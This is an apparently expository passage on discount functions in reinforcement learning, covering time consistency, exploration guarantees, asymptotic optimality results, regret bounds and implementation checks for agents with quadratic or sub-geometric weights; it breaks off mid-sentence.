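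Raising γ towards 1 solves this example, but Naik and colleagues object that the critical value of γ needed depends on the unknown environment, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments support the first point. On a small navigation task, the critical value was about 0.83. Q-learning settled on worse policies when γ was below this value and learned more slowly when γ was above it. In other tasks, the critical value changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards.

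The instability may be partly avoidable. *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* compares two algorithms that estimate a policy's value with a linear formula, one for discounted reward and one for average reward. As γ tends to 1, their estimates approach each other, apart from a constant. The paper argues that the algorithms also learn similarly if the constant term is scaled appropriately.

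Quadratic discounting removes the need to choose γ in the two-route example. The agent goes right at step t if 2γ_(t+4) exceeds γ_t, which holds from step 10 on. It reaches the fork at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, so it goes left twice and right every time after that. Its average reward tends to 0.4 and would do the same with a longer delay, although the agent would switch to the right later.

Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward in processes where every policy keeps returning to all states, but they describe its drawbacks in other processes. Rewards in states that the agent eventually leaves for good don't affect the average. If a game ends in a final state with reward 0, every policy has an average of 0, whether it wins or loses. They fix this by adding a step that restarts the game. Algorithms for average reward may also require knowledge of whether the process can split into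 separate parts that the agent never leaves, and basic value iteration is no longer guaranteed to converge.

Their account also weakens the claim that discounted learning is not an optimisation problem. Many algorithms maximise the expected discounted value from the starting state. This value is a single number for each policy, so there can be a best policy among those a limited network can represent. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because it gives too much weight to the start of the agent's life.

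That objection also applies to quadratic weights, since 99 per cent of their mass at step 1 lies in the first 99 steps. This doesn't harm an agent that can represent every policy, because time consistency ensures that its best plan at step 1 is still the best plan at step 1,000. But if a limited network has to act the same way at both steps, the policy that is best by the weights at step 1 is chosen mostly for the early steps, and may be a poor one for the rest of the agent's life.

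## Checking that the agent will explore enough to learn

An agent that does not know its environment has to try actions whose results it cannot predict, and each trial costs reward that it could have earned in the meantime. The discount sequence limits this cost. Suppose that at step t the agent spends Δ steps on a trial and then returns to the best policy. Even if it earns nothing during the trial, it loses at most the share

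1 − Γ_(t+Δ)/Γ_t

of the remaining weight, as long as the trial does no lasting damage. For geometric weights this share is 1 − γ^Δ at every age. For quadratic weights it is Δ/(t + Δ), which shrinks as the agent gets older. The table gives the share for a trial of 100 steps.

| Discounting | Age 100 | Age 10,000 | Age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Sub-geometric | about 98% | about 39% | about 5% |
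| Quadratic | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

### A geometric agent can settle on the worse arm

A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a prior probability to each environment it considers possible, updates these probabilities as it observes, and maximises the discounted value averaged over the environments. It therefore explores only when the information is worth more, under its own discount weights, than the reward it gives up. With geometric weights, it can stop exploring too early and never correct a wrong belief.

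Suppose a bandit has two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5, and arm B gives 1 or 0. The agent thinks B is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80 per cent of the time, or bad, succeeding 20 per cent of the time. It starts with B. Each success multiplies the odds that B is good by 4, and each failure divides them by 4, so after two failures the odds are 1 to 16. With γ = 0.9, pulling B once more is then worth at most 0.476, even allowing for the chance that a success would change the agent's mind. Arm A is worth 0.5, so the agent switches to A.

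From then on, the agent learns nothing about B, so its beliefs stay the same. Its relative weights also stay the same, so it pulls A at every later step. If B is good, this mistake loses the agent 0.3 per step forever. A good B has a (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16 chance of being abandoned this way, which is the probability that its failures ever outnumber its successes by two. Raising γ makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out.

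| γ | Excess of failures at which the agent gives up on B | Chance that it gives up on a good arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

The agent is wrong only about the arm it no longer pulls. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, whatever the discount. Here the agent correctly expects 0.5 from arm A.

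With quadratic weights, the agent eventually tries B again. Suppose it also puts the odds at 1 to 16, and considers pulling B 21 times, then keeping B if most pulls succeeded and returning to A otherwise. It expects 0.235 per step during the trial and about 0.517 afterwards. From age 321 on, the trial takes up so little of the remaining weight that this plan is worth more than the 0.5 from staying with A, so never trying B again is no longer optimal.

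A designer can also make an agent with geometric discounting learn by adding exploration that the agent would not choose itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that in a bandit, picking a random arm with probability 1/t at step t is enough.

### When the Bayes-optimal agent learns

A policy is self-optimising for a class of environments if its value converges to the optimal value in each of them. Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimising for a finite or countable class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too, provided every environment in the class has a positive prior probability.

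To see why, let L_ν(π) be the loss of policy π in environment ν, that is, the optimal value minus the value of π. Let w_ν be the agent's present belief in ν, let μ be the true environment, and let π be a self-optimising policy. Then

w_μ L_μ(Bayes) ≤ Σ w_ν L_ν(Bayes) ≤ Σ w_ν L_ν(π), summed over all ν in the class.

The first inequality holds because no loss is negative. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, and therefore the lowest average loss. The right-hand side tends to zero, since every L_ν(π) does. It follows that L_μ(Bayes) also tends to zero, provided w_μ does not. Hutter shows that the probability of the history under the agent's mixture of beliefs, divided by its probability under μ, never rises in expectation and so converges to a finite number. The belief w_μ is the prior divided by this ratio, so with probability one it stays above some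 positive number.

The guarantee is weak when the agent's belief in the true environment, w_μ, is small. If w_μ is 0.01 and π has an average loss of 0.001, the inequality only guarantees that the agent's loss is at most 0.1.

The discount does not appear in this theorem, but it affects whether a self-optimising policy exists. Hutter proves that one exists for ergodic Markov decision processes if γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1. In his proof, an agent at age k ignores everything it has seen, acts at random for Δ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from those steps, and then follows the policy that is optimal for its estimates. The estimation error shrinks like 1/√Δ. For any fixed Δ, the ratio Γ_(k+Δ)/Γ_k tends to 1 as k grows, so the value lost during the random phase tends to zero. If Δ also grows with k, but slowly enough, both this loss and the estimation error tend to zero.

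With quadratic weights, for example, Δ can grow like k^(2/3). Both the value lost in the random phase and the estimation error then shrink like k^(−1/3). At age 1,000,000, the phase lasts 10,000 steps and reduces the value by at most 1 per cent. Hutter's theorem for an agent with a fixed lifetime m has the same rate, with a random phase of about m^(2/3) steps and a loss in average reward of order m^(−1/3).

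The proof text mistakenly gives infinity as the limit of the ratio γ_(k+1)/γ_k that ensures a growing horizon. This is a misprint, and the theorem correctly gives the limit as 1. Weights whose ratio tended to infinity could not have a finite sum.

The two theorems imply that a Bayes-optimal agent with quadratic, power or sub-geometric weights learns to act optimally in every ergodic Markov decision process it considers possible. Hutter believed that this was new even for bandits. Earlier Bayesian approaches had used a fixed lifetime or geometric weights, and the example of the agent stuck with arm A shows that the conclusion fails for geometric weights.

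The theorems give little idea of how long the learning takes. Hutter bounds the number of observations of each transition using the chance that random actions lead to the right state. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, his bound guarantees about one observation in 10^14 steps. Real processes are usually much easier to explore, but the proof doesn't use that.

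Hutter also proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal under every discount, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all the environments and better in one. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee learning, because the agent with geometric discounting in the bandit is Pareto-optimal too.

### Learning in every computable environment

In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter asked what an agent can achieve in a much larger class, that of all deterministic environments that a computer program can simulate. They measured success by the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value, both computed from the history the agent has produced. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the average gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows.

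A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and an agent with geometric discounting pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The gap is at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, so the agent isn't strongly optimal, but the steps become so rare that the average gap tends to zero.

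Self-optimising is a stronger property than strong optimality, because it requires convergence after every history, including those in which someone else chose the actions.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in this class if the discount is computable, as all the usual ones are. Suppose that the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". With γ = 0.99, a run of 29 steps takes up a quarter of the remaining weight, so after some step T the agent never plays "down" 29 times in a row. Now suppose a second environment is identical except that, after step T, 29 consecutive plays of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this reward, so it earns at most 1/2 per step, while a policy that always plays "down" has a value of about 3/4.

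A computable deterministic policy cannot be even weakly optimal under any discount function. The proof uses an environment that runs the policy's program to predict the agent's next action, then gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes that action and 1 if it takes any other. The agent always gets 0, although the optimal value is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter point out that such an environment is roughly as complex as the agent and works against it, which is unusual unless the environment contains another learning agent.

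### Why quadratic weights make the problem harder

For quadratic weights, Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4, and an agent plays "down" from step t to step 2t. At each step in the first half of this trial, at least a quarter of the agent's remaining discount weight falls on the rest of the trial, so its value is at least 1/16 below the optimum. These steps make up a quarter of the steps up to 2t, so the average gap at step 2t is at least 1/64, however large t is.

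If the agent made infinitely many such trials, its average gap would keep returning to 1/64 or more, so a weakly optimal agent can make only finitely many. After some step T, it never again plays "down" from a step t to step 2t. The second environment pays 1 for every "down" after such a trial, provided the trial starts after T. The agent never completes one and its value stays at 1/2 or less. An agent that starts the trial immediately spends half of its remaining weight on steps that pay 1/4 and the other half on steps that pay 1, for a value of about 5/8. The gap is therefore about 1/8 at every later age, and so is its average in the long run. (The printed definition of the second environment assigns the reward of 1/2 to "down" before the unlocking, but the calculation requires it for "up".)

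With quadratic weights, a trial as long as the agent's age can lose up to half of the remaining value, but the rewards after the trial carry the other half of the weight. The agent would therefore lose too much value by running such trials regularly, but it could also lose too much by missing what they might reveal.

### A weakly optimal agent with geometric weights

For geometric weights, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal policy. Its model is the first environment, in a fixed list of all those in the class, that agrees with everything observed so far. Most of the time, it follows the policy that is optimal for this model. At each step n, it starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n and chooses its actions for the next log n steps by tossing a coin.

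The true environment is on the list and is always consistent with the observations, so the model can change only finitely often. Suppose that the final model led to bad actions over a lasting share of the agent's time. Infinitely many bursts would then start at such moments. With geometric weights, a fixed number of steps h covers nearly all of the value, and the bursts eventually last longer than h. In each burst, the coin tosses match the optimal actions for the next h steps with a fixed positive probability. Eventually they would match and produce a percept that contradicts the model, so the final model cannot lead to bad actions over a lasting share of the time.

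The bursts reduce average reward only slightly, because the agent spends about 100 of its first million steps exploring. But learning is extremely slow. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the bursts become as long as the half-mass horizon, 69 steps, only at about age 10^30. No program can carry out the policy for the full class, because no program can find the first environment on the list that fits the history. A program with a source of random numbers can carry it out for smaller classes that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

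Lattimore and Hutter expected the construction to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t, and the impossibility result to horizons that are infinitely often at least proportional to age. They left open the horizons in between, including the sub-geometric one, which grows like √t.

### Why the two sets of results agree

Quadratic weights help the Bayes-optimal agent in the 2002 result but rule out a weakly optimal policy in the 2011 result, because the two results concern different classes of environments. In a given ergodic Markov decision process, the number of steps needed for a useful trial doesn't depend on the agent's age, so an agent with quadratic weights only has to wait until a trial of that length takes up a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. A general computable environment may instead require a trial whose length grows with the agent's age, and with quadratic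 weights the fraction taken up by such a trial never becomes small.

Geometric weights make weak optimality possible partly by lowering the standard, because the agent is compared with a policy that is optimal under the same discount. With γ = 0.99, a reward that takes 1,000 steps to unlock adds at most 0.00004 to the value, so an agent that never discovers it is still almost optimal. A quadratic agent at age 1,000 would lose up to half of its value by missing the same reward. A weakly optimal geometric agent may therefore earn much less in the long run than a quadratic agent that is not weakly optimal.

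Neither result shows that the Bayes-optimal agent is weakly optimal in the larger class. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent for all computable environments, is not weakly optimal because it eventually stops exploring. This does not contradict Hutter's theorem, since no policy is self-optimising for that class.

### Adding exploration to a Bayesian agent

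Later agents keep the Bayesian beliefs but explore more than the Bayes-optimal policy would. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp alternates between acting Bayes-optimally and phases of maximising its expected information gain. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) reports that BayesExp is weakly optimal in countable classes of random environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The precise condition is that H_t(ε_t)/t tends to zero for some sequence ε_t that also tends to zero. Sub-geometric weights satisfy this with, for example, ε_t = 1/t. At age 1,000,000 the horizon is then about 28,000 steps, or 2.8 per cent of the agent's age.

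Thompson sampling is a simpler method. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy for that environment for H_t(ε_t) steps, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that, for every environment in a countable class, this method is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that the expected gap to the optimal value tends to zero. The proof requires no condition on the horizon, so it also covers quadratic weights. The result is consistent with the impossibility result because optimality in mean lets the agent make a trial that loses a lot of value at any age, as long as the probability of such a trial tends to zero.

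Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, even with geometric weights. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1/2, and taking the other action twice leads to a larger reward that may become available at some unknown step or never. Even if the larger reward never becomes available, the agent has to check for it infinitely often. Halfway through each check, turning back would have a value of γ/2, but the agent continues and gets at most γ²/2. For γ = 0.9, the gap is at least 0.045 each time.

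Thompson sampling can also explore too much compared with a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose that arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 0.95, exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1 and loses 0.05 per step relative to the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one. If it drops each wrong arm after a single pull, it loses about 50 in total, so its total reward exceeds the Bayes-optimal agent's only after about 1,000 steps.

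Leike and colleagues left open whether a policy that uses randomness could be strongly optimal. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter presented such an agent in 2019. The environments with "up" and "down" show why randomness helps. Suppose a geometric agent plays "down" with probability 1/ln t, independently at each step. Its expected loss tends to zero because "down" becomes ever less likely. Yet with probability one it plays "down" 29 times in a row infinitely often, so it would find the hidden reward. A deterministic agent that starts a run of 29 is certain to incur the loss from all 29 steps, whereas the random agent is always likely to stop soon. The first such run would take on the order of 10^62 steps to appear, so the example only shows that the proof for deterministic policies doesn't extend to random ones.

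The quadratic proof has the same limitation, since a random agent can pass the test that every deterministic agent fails. Suppose an agent starts its trials at ages 2, 4, 8 and so on, and breaks off the j-th trial at each step s with probability log_2(j)/s (capped at 1). It completes the j-th trial with a probability of about 1/j, which is enough for it to complete infinitely many trials. But partway through the j-th trial, the rest of the trial takes up on average less than about 1/(1 + log_2 j) of the remaining weight, and this share tends to zero as j grows. This example does not settle whether some random policy is weakly optimal for quadratic weights in all computable environments.

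### From a small gap to low regret

A designer may care more about the total reward than about the gap in discounted value. Leike and colleagues define the regret over m steps as the highest expected total reward any policy could earn in those steps, minus what the agent earns. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average regret per step tends to zero.

They prove that this happens for every policy that is optimal in mean, provided that the environment is recoverable, the weights are positive and never increase, and H_t(ε)/t tends to zero for every ε. An environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the best value available after following even the worst policy for t steps approaches, on average, the best value available after acting optimally for t steps.

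The condition on the horizon comes from a bound on the total shortfall. Let d_k be the difference at step k between the expected rewards of the best policy for m steps and those of the agent. If the discounted value of these differences is below ε at every step from t_0 on, then

d_1 + … + d_m ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + H_m(ε)(1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

The last term allows for an agent that gives up reward before step m in return for reward after it. For sub-geometric weights, ε = 0.01 and m = 1,000,000, this term is about 9,400, less than 1 per cent of m. For quadratic weights it is about 101m, which is more than the agent could lose. Leike and colleagues explain that if the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, the agent may infinitely often explore for a fixed share of the horizon, each time losing a fixed share of all the reward so far.

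Geometric weights meet the conditions on the discount but make recoverability hard to satisfy. If a bad policy can leave the agent ten steps away from the only rewarding state, an agent with γ = 0.9 loses up to 65 per cent of its value, however old it is. With a growing horizon, the loss from those ten steps shrinks. Leike and colleagues note that a finite process in which some policy leads from any state to any other is always recoverable if the horizon grows without limit, but may not be if the horizon stays bounded.

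The earlier investment example is not recoverable for γ = 0.9, where the agent never invests and so its regret is almost 0.5 per step. With sub-geometric weights, the agent invests at step 61 and loses 30 in total, however long it runs. With quadratic weights, it invests at step 24 and loses 11.5. The horizon condition is thus sufficient for low regret but not necessary.

### A model-free agent with a bounded horizon

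BayesExp and Thompson sampling both reason about possible environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces an agent called AIQI that instead predicts its own discounted return over the next H steps for each action, based on past histories and the returns that followed them. With a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

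The paper proves that, with probability one, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen ε of the optimal value. The main assumption is that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true distribution of its returns. This is demanding because the returns depend on the agent's later behaviour, which depends on its predictions.

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a random action at most once in 10,000 steps, predictions over 917 steps, and returns rounded down in increments of at most 0.0001. All these parameters depend on 1 − γ, because small errors at each step add up over the agent's horizon. The extension to general weights covers only sequences that fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence, whose constant replaces γ. If the horizon kept growing, the errors from a fixed exploration rate would add up over more and more steps.

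AIQI also has to generate its own experience. The paper describes an environment with repeated episodes, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses action 1 at every step of an episode. Any other first action brings a smaller but certain reward. If AIQI learns from the records of a policy that starts with action 1 but fails to repeat it often enough to make that start look worse than the alternatives, it learns to avoid action 1. AIQI is therefore not self-optimising, even though always choosing action 1 is optimal in this environment.

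The following table shows which sequences meet the conditions of these results.

| Guarantee | Condition on the weights | Geometric | Sub-geometric | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent learns in ergodic Markov decision processes | γ_(k+1)/γ_k tends to 1 | no | yes | yes |
| BayesExp is weakly optimal | horizon grows more slowly than age | yes | yes | no |
| Thompson sampling is optimal in mean | none | yes | yes | yes |
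| Low regret in recoverable environments | positive, never increasing, horizon grows more slowly than age | yes | yes | no |
| Finite processes without traps are recoverable | horizon grows without limit | no | yes | yes |
| AIQI comes within ε of the optimum | γ_(k+1)/γ_k stays below some λ < 1 | yes | no | no |

Sub-geometric weights meet every condition except the last. Their horizon grows without limit, which the Bayes-optimal agent needs, but it grows more slowly than age, so the regret theorem's requirement is also met. They are therefore the best supported choice for an agent that has to learn in a recoverable environment, although the advantage appears late. At age 10,000, the agent can still lose 39 per cent of the remaining value in a trial of 100 steps.

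### Traps

All the criteria based on the value gap compare the agent with the best policy from its present situation. If the agent has fallen into a trap where every action gives reward 0, the best value is also 0 and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as unavoidable for learning in environments with irreversible mistakes.

Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, because it might contain a hidden treasure. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and has a lever it can pull once. In one environment the lever raises the reward to 1 forever, and in another it lowers the reward to 0 forever. The two look the same until the agent pulls the lever. An agent that never pulls it has a gap of almost 0.5 at every late age in the first environment, so a weakly optimal agent must pull it. Because the agent can't tell the environments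 apart beforehand, it also pulls the lever in the second, where its rewards and its gap both drop to zero.

A Bayes-optimal agent that gives the treasure a probability of 10 per cent values pulling the lever at about 0.1 and does not pull it. This is sensible, but it fails weak optimality. No choice of discount changes this as long as the lever's effect is permanent and immediate. Regret does include the damage, since it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step, but no agent can keep its regret low in both environments. The regret theorem avoids this problem by assuming recoverability, and Hutter's result for Markov decision processes avoids it by assuming ergodicity. To rely on either result, a designer has to know beforehand that the agent cannot do anything irreversible.

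## Building and testing an agent with a general discount

A program with a general discount differs from an ordinary one in only a few places. It needs a clock, a discount factor that changes from step to step and, if it plans by searching ahead, a search depth that suits its age. Mistakes in these parts are easy to miss because many have no effect with geometric weights, which programmers usually test first.

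### The clock and the backup

The program has to store the agent's age t and save it with the rest of the agent's memory, so that a restart does not reset it to 1. If the agent learns from recorded experience, each record should include the age at which the agent acted, as in the algorithms of Moghimi and colleagues. In a Markov decision process, one record can also train the values for other ages, because the environment responds the same way at every age.

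A backup is the step that updates the value of an action from the values one step later. With λ_t = Γ_(t+1)/Γ_t, it is

Q_t(s, a) = E[(1 − λ_t) r_t + λ_t max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Moghimi and colleagues do not divide by the remaining mass, so their version is

Q_t(s, a) = E[r_t + (γ_(t+1)/γ_t) max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)].

Both versions rank actions the same way, but each needs its own factor. For quadratic weights, the factor is t/(t + 1) in the first version and t/(t + 2) in the second. Using t/(t + 1) in the second version gives the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, whose sum is infinite. Using t/(t + 2) in the first version gives weights that fall like 1/k³, so the half-mass horizon is about 0.41 times the agent's age instead of equal to it. Neither mistake makes the agent inconsistent, so a consistency test won't detect either one. With geometric weights, both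 factors equal γ, so swapping them has no effect.

Two simple tests catch these errors. If every reward is 1, the first version should give a value of 1 at every age. If the rewards are 0 for the next 100 steps and 1 afterwards, a quadratic agent at age 100 should give a value of 0.5. An agent with the wrong factor passes the first test but gives about 0.25 in the second. The investment example can serve as a third test, since a correct quadratic agent invests at step 24.

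As the horizon grows, value estimates must also become more precise. At age 10,000, a single reward of 1 changes a quadratic agent's value by only about 0.0001. A neural network's estimates, if accurate only to within 0.01, are too coarse to show whether an action gains or loses one reward. Dividing by γ_t instead of Γ_t does not help, because the values then range up to 10,001 and the required relative precision is the same.

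### Choosing the search depth

A planner that searches N steps ahead leaves out a share Γ_(t+N)/Γ_t of the remaining discount weight. To keep this share below ε, N must be at least the effective horizon H_t(ε). With geometric weights, the same N works at every age. With quadratic weights, N must grow with age, because a 100-step search covers half of the remaining weight at age 100 but only 1 per cent at age 10,000.

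In the investment example, a quadratic agent with a fixed search depth of N steps prefers investing now to never investing only if N is greater than 20 and its age is above 10N/(N − 20).

| Search depth | Step at which the quadratic agent invests |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | never |
| 21 | 211 |
| 25 | 51 |
| 30 | 31 |
| 35 or more | 24 |

Searching a tree of action sequences soon becomes impossible as the depth grows, since two actions give 1,024 sequences of ten steps and about 10^30 sequences of 100 steps. If the environment is known and has few states, the program can instead work backwards from a distant step T, computing one value per state at each step, so the computation grows only in proportion to T. Ignoring rewards from step T onward changes a quadratic agent's value at age t by at most t/T.

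Another option is to search a few steps ahead and use an estimated value for the state reached at the end. After h steps, this estimate has the weight Γ_(t+h)/Γ_t, so if a quadratic agent searches 100 steps at age 10,000, 99 per cent of any error in the estimate carries over into the value it computes. Search helps the agent account for details of the next few steps, but the computed value depends almost entirely on the estimate.

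A designer can also limit how far the horizon grows by capping the ratio γ_(t+1)/γ_t at some constant below 1, as Moghimi and colleagues suggest. With quadratic weights and a cap of 0.99, the agent discounts geometrically from step 198 on. The capped weights are still a discount sequence, so the agent stays consistent. The cap removes about half of the total weight beyond the step where it takes effect, so the program also has to recompute λ_t for the earlier steps.

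### What the regret bound for a fixed depth covers

Cutting off the search turns a consistent discount into a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter use their continuity theorem to bound the resulting loss, but a direct argument also works. Let W_t be the highest weighted reward that any policy can collect in the N steps from t on. The agent takes the first action of the best plan for this window. At the next step, the rest of that plan is still available and the window includes one additional step, so

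W_t ≤ γ_t r_t + W_(t+1).

Adding up these inequalities for steps 1 to N − 1 gives

W_1 ≤ γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_(N−1) r_(N−1) + W_N.

The window that starts at step N contains one step of the first window, step N itself, and N − 1 later steps. The agent's loss within its first window is therefore at most

γ_(N+1) + γ_(N+2) + … + γ_(2N−1).

Lattimore and Hutter give the sum from N to 2N − 2 instead. Their sum starts one step earlier, so it is also a valid bound if the weights never increase. With quadratic weights, the bound is about 1/(2N), or 0.005 for a depth of 100. If the weights have a finite sum, the bound tends to zero as N grows, and they conclude that the errors of a sufficiently deep search do not build up badly over time.

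However, the bound counts only the first N rewards, weighted as they are at step 1. In the investment example, an agent with a depth of 20 loses nothing by this measure, because never investing is the best plan for its first window. Under the full weights, the agent at step 1 loses 0.009 by never investing. At age 10,000, its value is 0.5 when it could be 0.999.

The consistency test should use the weights the program actually applies to the rewards, recorded at two or more ages. For a quadratic agent with a depth of 100, the ratios of neighbouring weights should be the same at ages 10 and 11 except at the end of the window, where step 110 has no weight at age 10 and a positive weight at age 11. A difference anywhere else points to an error other than the cut-off, such as a weight that depends on the delay.

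### The AIXIjs experiments

Lamont and colleagues tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in AIXIjs, a simulator for general reinforcement learning agents that runs in a web browser. Their agent knew the environment exactly, so only the discount and the search could explain its behaviour. The agent faced the choice described earlier, between a reward of 4 and a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. Taking the small reward sent it back to the start of the route.

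The planner used Monte Carlo tree search. It simulated thousands of action sequences from the current step and chose which actions to explore by the score

(average return)/(depth × reward range) + C √(ln n/n_a),

where n is the number of simulations that have reached this point and n_a is the number that then tried action a. The constant C determines how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried.

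| Discount | Settings tested | Depth | Simulations | C | Total reward in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ from 0.1 to 1.0 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 792 up to γ = 0.4, 33,000 from γ = 0.6 |
| Hyperbolic | κ from 1.0 to 3.0 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 33,000 below κ = 1.8, 792 from κ = 1.8 |
| Power | β = 1.01 | 7 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 15,412 |

The average reward of an agent that always takes the small reward settles near 4, while that of an agent that always follows the route zigzags towards 167, jumping every six steps when the large reward arrives. The power agent's average stayed near 4 for about 100 steps. It then began to collect large rewards, with a few small ones in between, and by the end it followed the route without interruption. Its total of 15,412 must consist of 15 large and 103 small rewards, because no other combination with that total fits into 200 steps.

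Among the hyperbolic agents, only the one with κ = 1.8 was inconsistent, as it kept postponing the route. With larger κ, the agent planned to take the small reward ten times in a row and did so, which is short-sighted but consistent. The full paper mistakenly swaps the two ranges of κ, which makes the agents seem more patient as κ grows. The extended abstract by Lamont and colleagues has the ranges in the expected order.

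The program tested for inconsistency by comparing each action only with the plan from one step before. The end of a ten-step plan is unreliable because the search stops before a route that starts in the second half pays off. Using only the previous step's plan reduces false alarms, but the test can miss an agent that changes its plan for more distant steps.

### Why the power agent changed its behaviour

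On their poster, Lamont and colleagues write that the growing effective horizon directly caused the power agent's switch near step 100. But the planner searched at most seven steps ahead, so the weight of later rewards could not affect its choice. The agent's age could affect the choice only through the weights within those seven steps, which become more equal over time. At step 1, a reward five steps later has 16 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and at step 100 it has 95 per cent.

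This flattening alone can cause a switch. If the large reward were 30 instead of 1,000, an exact seven-step planner would take the small reward until about step 20 and then start the route. If it were about 25, the planner would switch near step 100. But with a reward of 1,000, the route is already better at step 1, where the large reward is worth about 164 and seven small rewards together are worth about 10. So neither the growing horizon nor the flattening of the weights explains the 100 short-sighted steps.

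The program was also more short-sighted than an exact planner in the other two experiments.

| Discount | When the program took the small reward | When an exact planner would take it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ = 0.4 and below | γ below about 0.36 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 and above | κ above about 8 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | steps 1 to about 100 | never |

For γ = 0.5, the agent switched back and forth. Under the printed formulas, the large reward is worth 31 and the small rewards together are worth 8, so the search error would have had to be large to cause this.

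Such errors are plausible because the search averages the returns of all simulations that pass through an action, including those that leave the route before the end. It can therefore undervalue a reward that requires six correct actions in a row. With power weights, the search also changes as the agent ages, because the program used the raw weights k^(−β), which shrink, while C stayed the same. In the score, a single small reward counts for about 0.0006 at step 1 and 0.000005 at step 100. Early on, the small reward can keep the search on the actions with the highest average returns so far. Later, the exploration term dominates and the search tries other sequences, including the route.

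Lamont and colleagues were aware of part of this problem, and they lowered C and used more simulations for power discounting because the shrinking weights would otherwise have made the policy erratic. In his thesis, Aslanides also varied the exploration constant in this kind of environment. Dividing all returns by the weight of the current step would keep the two terms on the same scale at every age. If the switch near step 100 then disappeared, the search would have caused it. The code may also have used different weights from the published ones, which one could check by printing the weights as the code runs.

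There are only 128 sequences of seven actions, so the planner could have evaluated each one exactly. Evaluating every sequence on a small problem first separates the effect of the discount from search errors.

### Learning over many horizons

In larger environments, an agent has to learn values from experience. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by William Fedus and colleagues, builds hyperbolic values from many geometric ones. A single neural network estimates a value for each of several constants γ, and the agent acts on their weighted sum. The method relies on Sozou's mixture of exponential discounts, which can also be written as

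1/(1 + κd) = ∫ u^(κd) du, taken from 0 to 1,

where d is the delay. Each u corresponds to a geometric discount with γ = u^κ, and a sum over a few values of u approximates the integral.

The method also works for quadratic weights, which are a mixture of geometric weights with density 2(1 − γ) over γ. At age t, the component with discount γ has a share proportional to (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), which is largest at γ = 1 − 1/t. As the agent ages, it therefore relies more and more on its estimates for the largest values of γ. Once 1 − 1/t exceeds the largest γ the network has learned, the agent's horizon can hardly grow.

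This sum is correct only if all the estimates are based on the same future policy. Suppose that two constants, 0.5 and 0.9, have equal weight, and the agent can choose between a reward of 1 now and 2 in three steps. The immediate reward, worth 1, is better under the first constant, and the later one, worth 1.46, is better under the second. Averaging these two values gives 1.23. But the agent can make only one choice, and the options have average values of 1 and 0.85.

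On Atari video games, the multi-horizon agent often outperformed Rainbow, a strong agent with a single γ. An agent that learned the same values but acted only on the one with the largest γ also did well. Fedus and colleagues therefore credit much of the improvement to learning over many horizons, which gives the network more quantities to predict and helps it form useful internal features. Their Atari results are weak evidence that hyperbolic preferences themselves help.

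### Why the policy should depend on time

Moghimi and colleagues object that this method produces the wrong kind of policy. It combines the estimates with the same weights at every step, so the agent restarts its hyperbolic discount each time it acts. The resulting policy depends only on the state, and in general it is not optimal for any fixed objective. If the hyperbolic weights are fixed at the start, the best policy depends on both the state and the agent's age.

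Their solution keeps the geometric estimates but changes how the agent combines them. If w_i is the initial weight of the estimate with constant γ_i, its weight at time t, counted from 0, is

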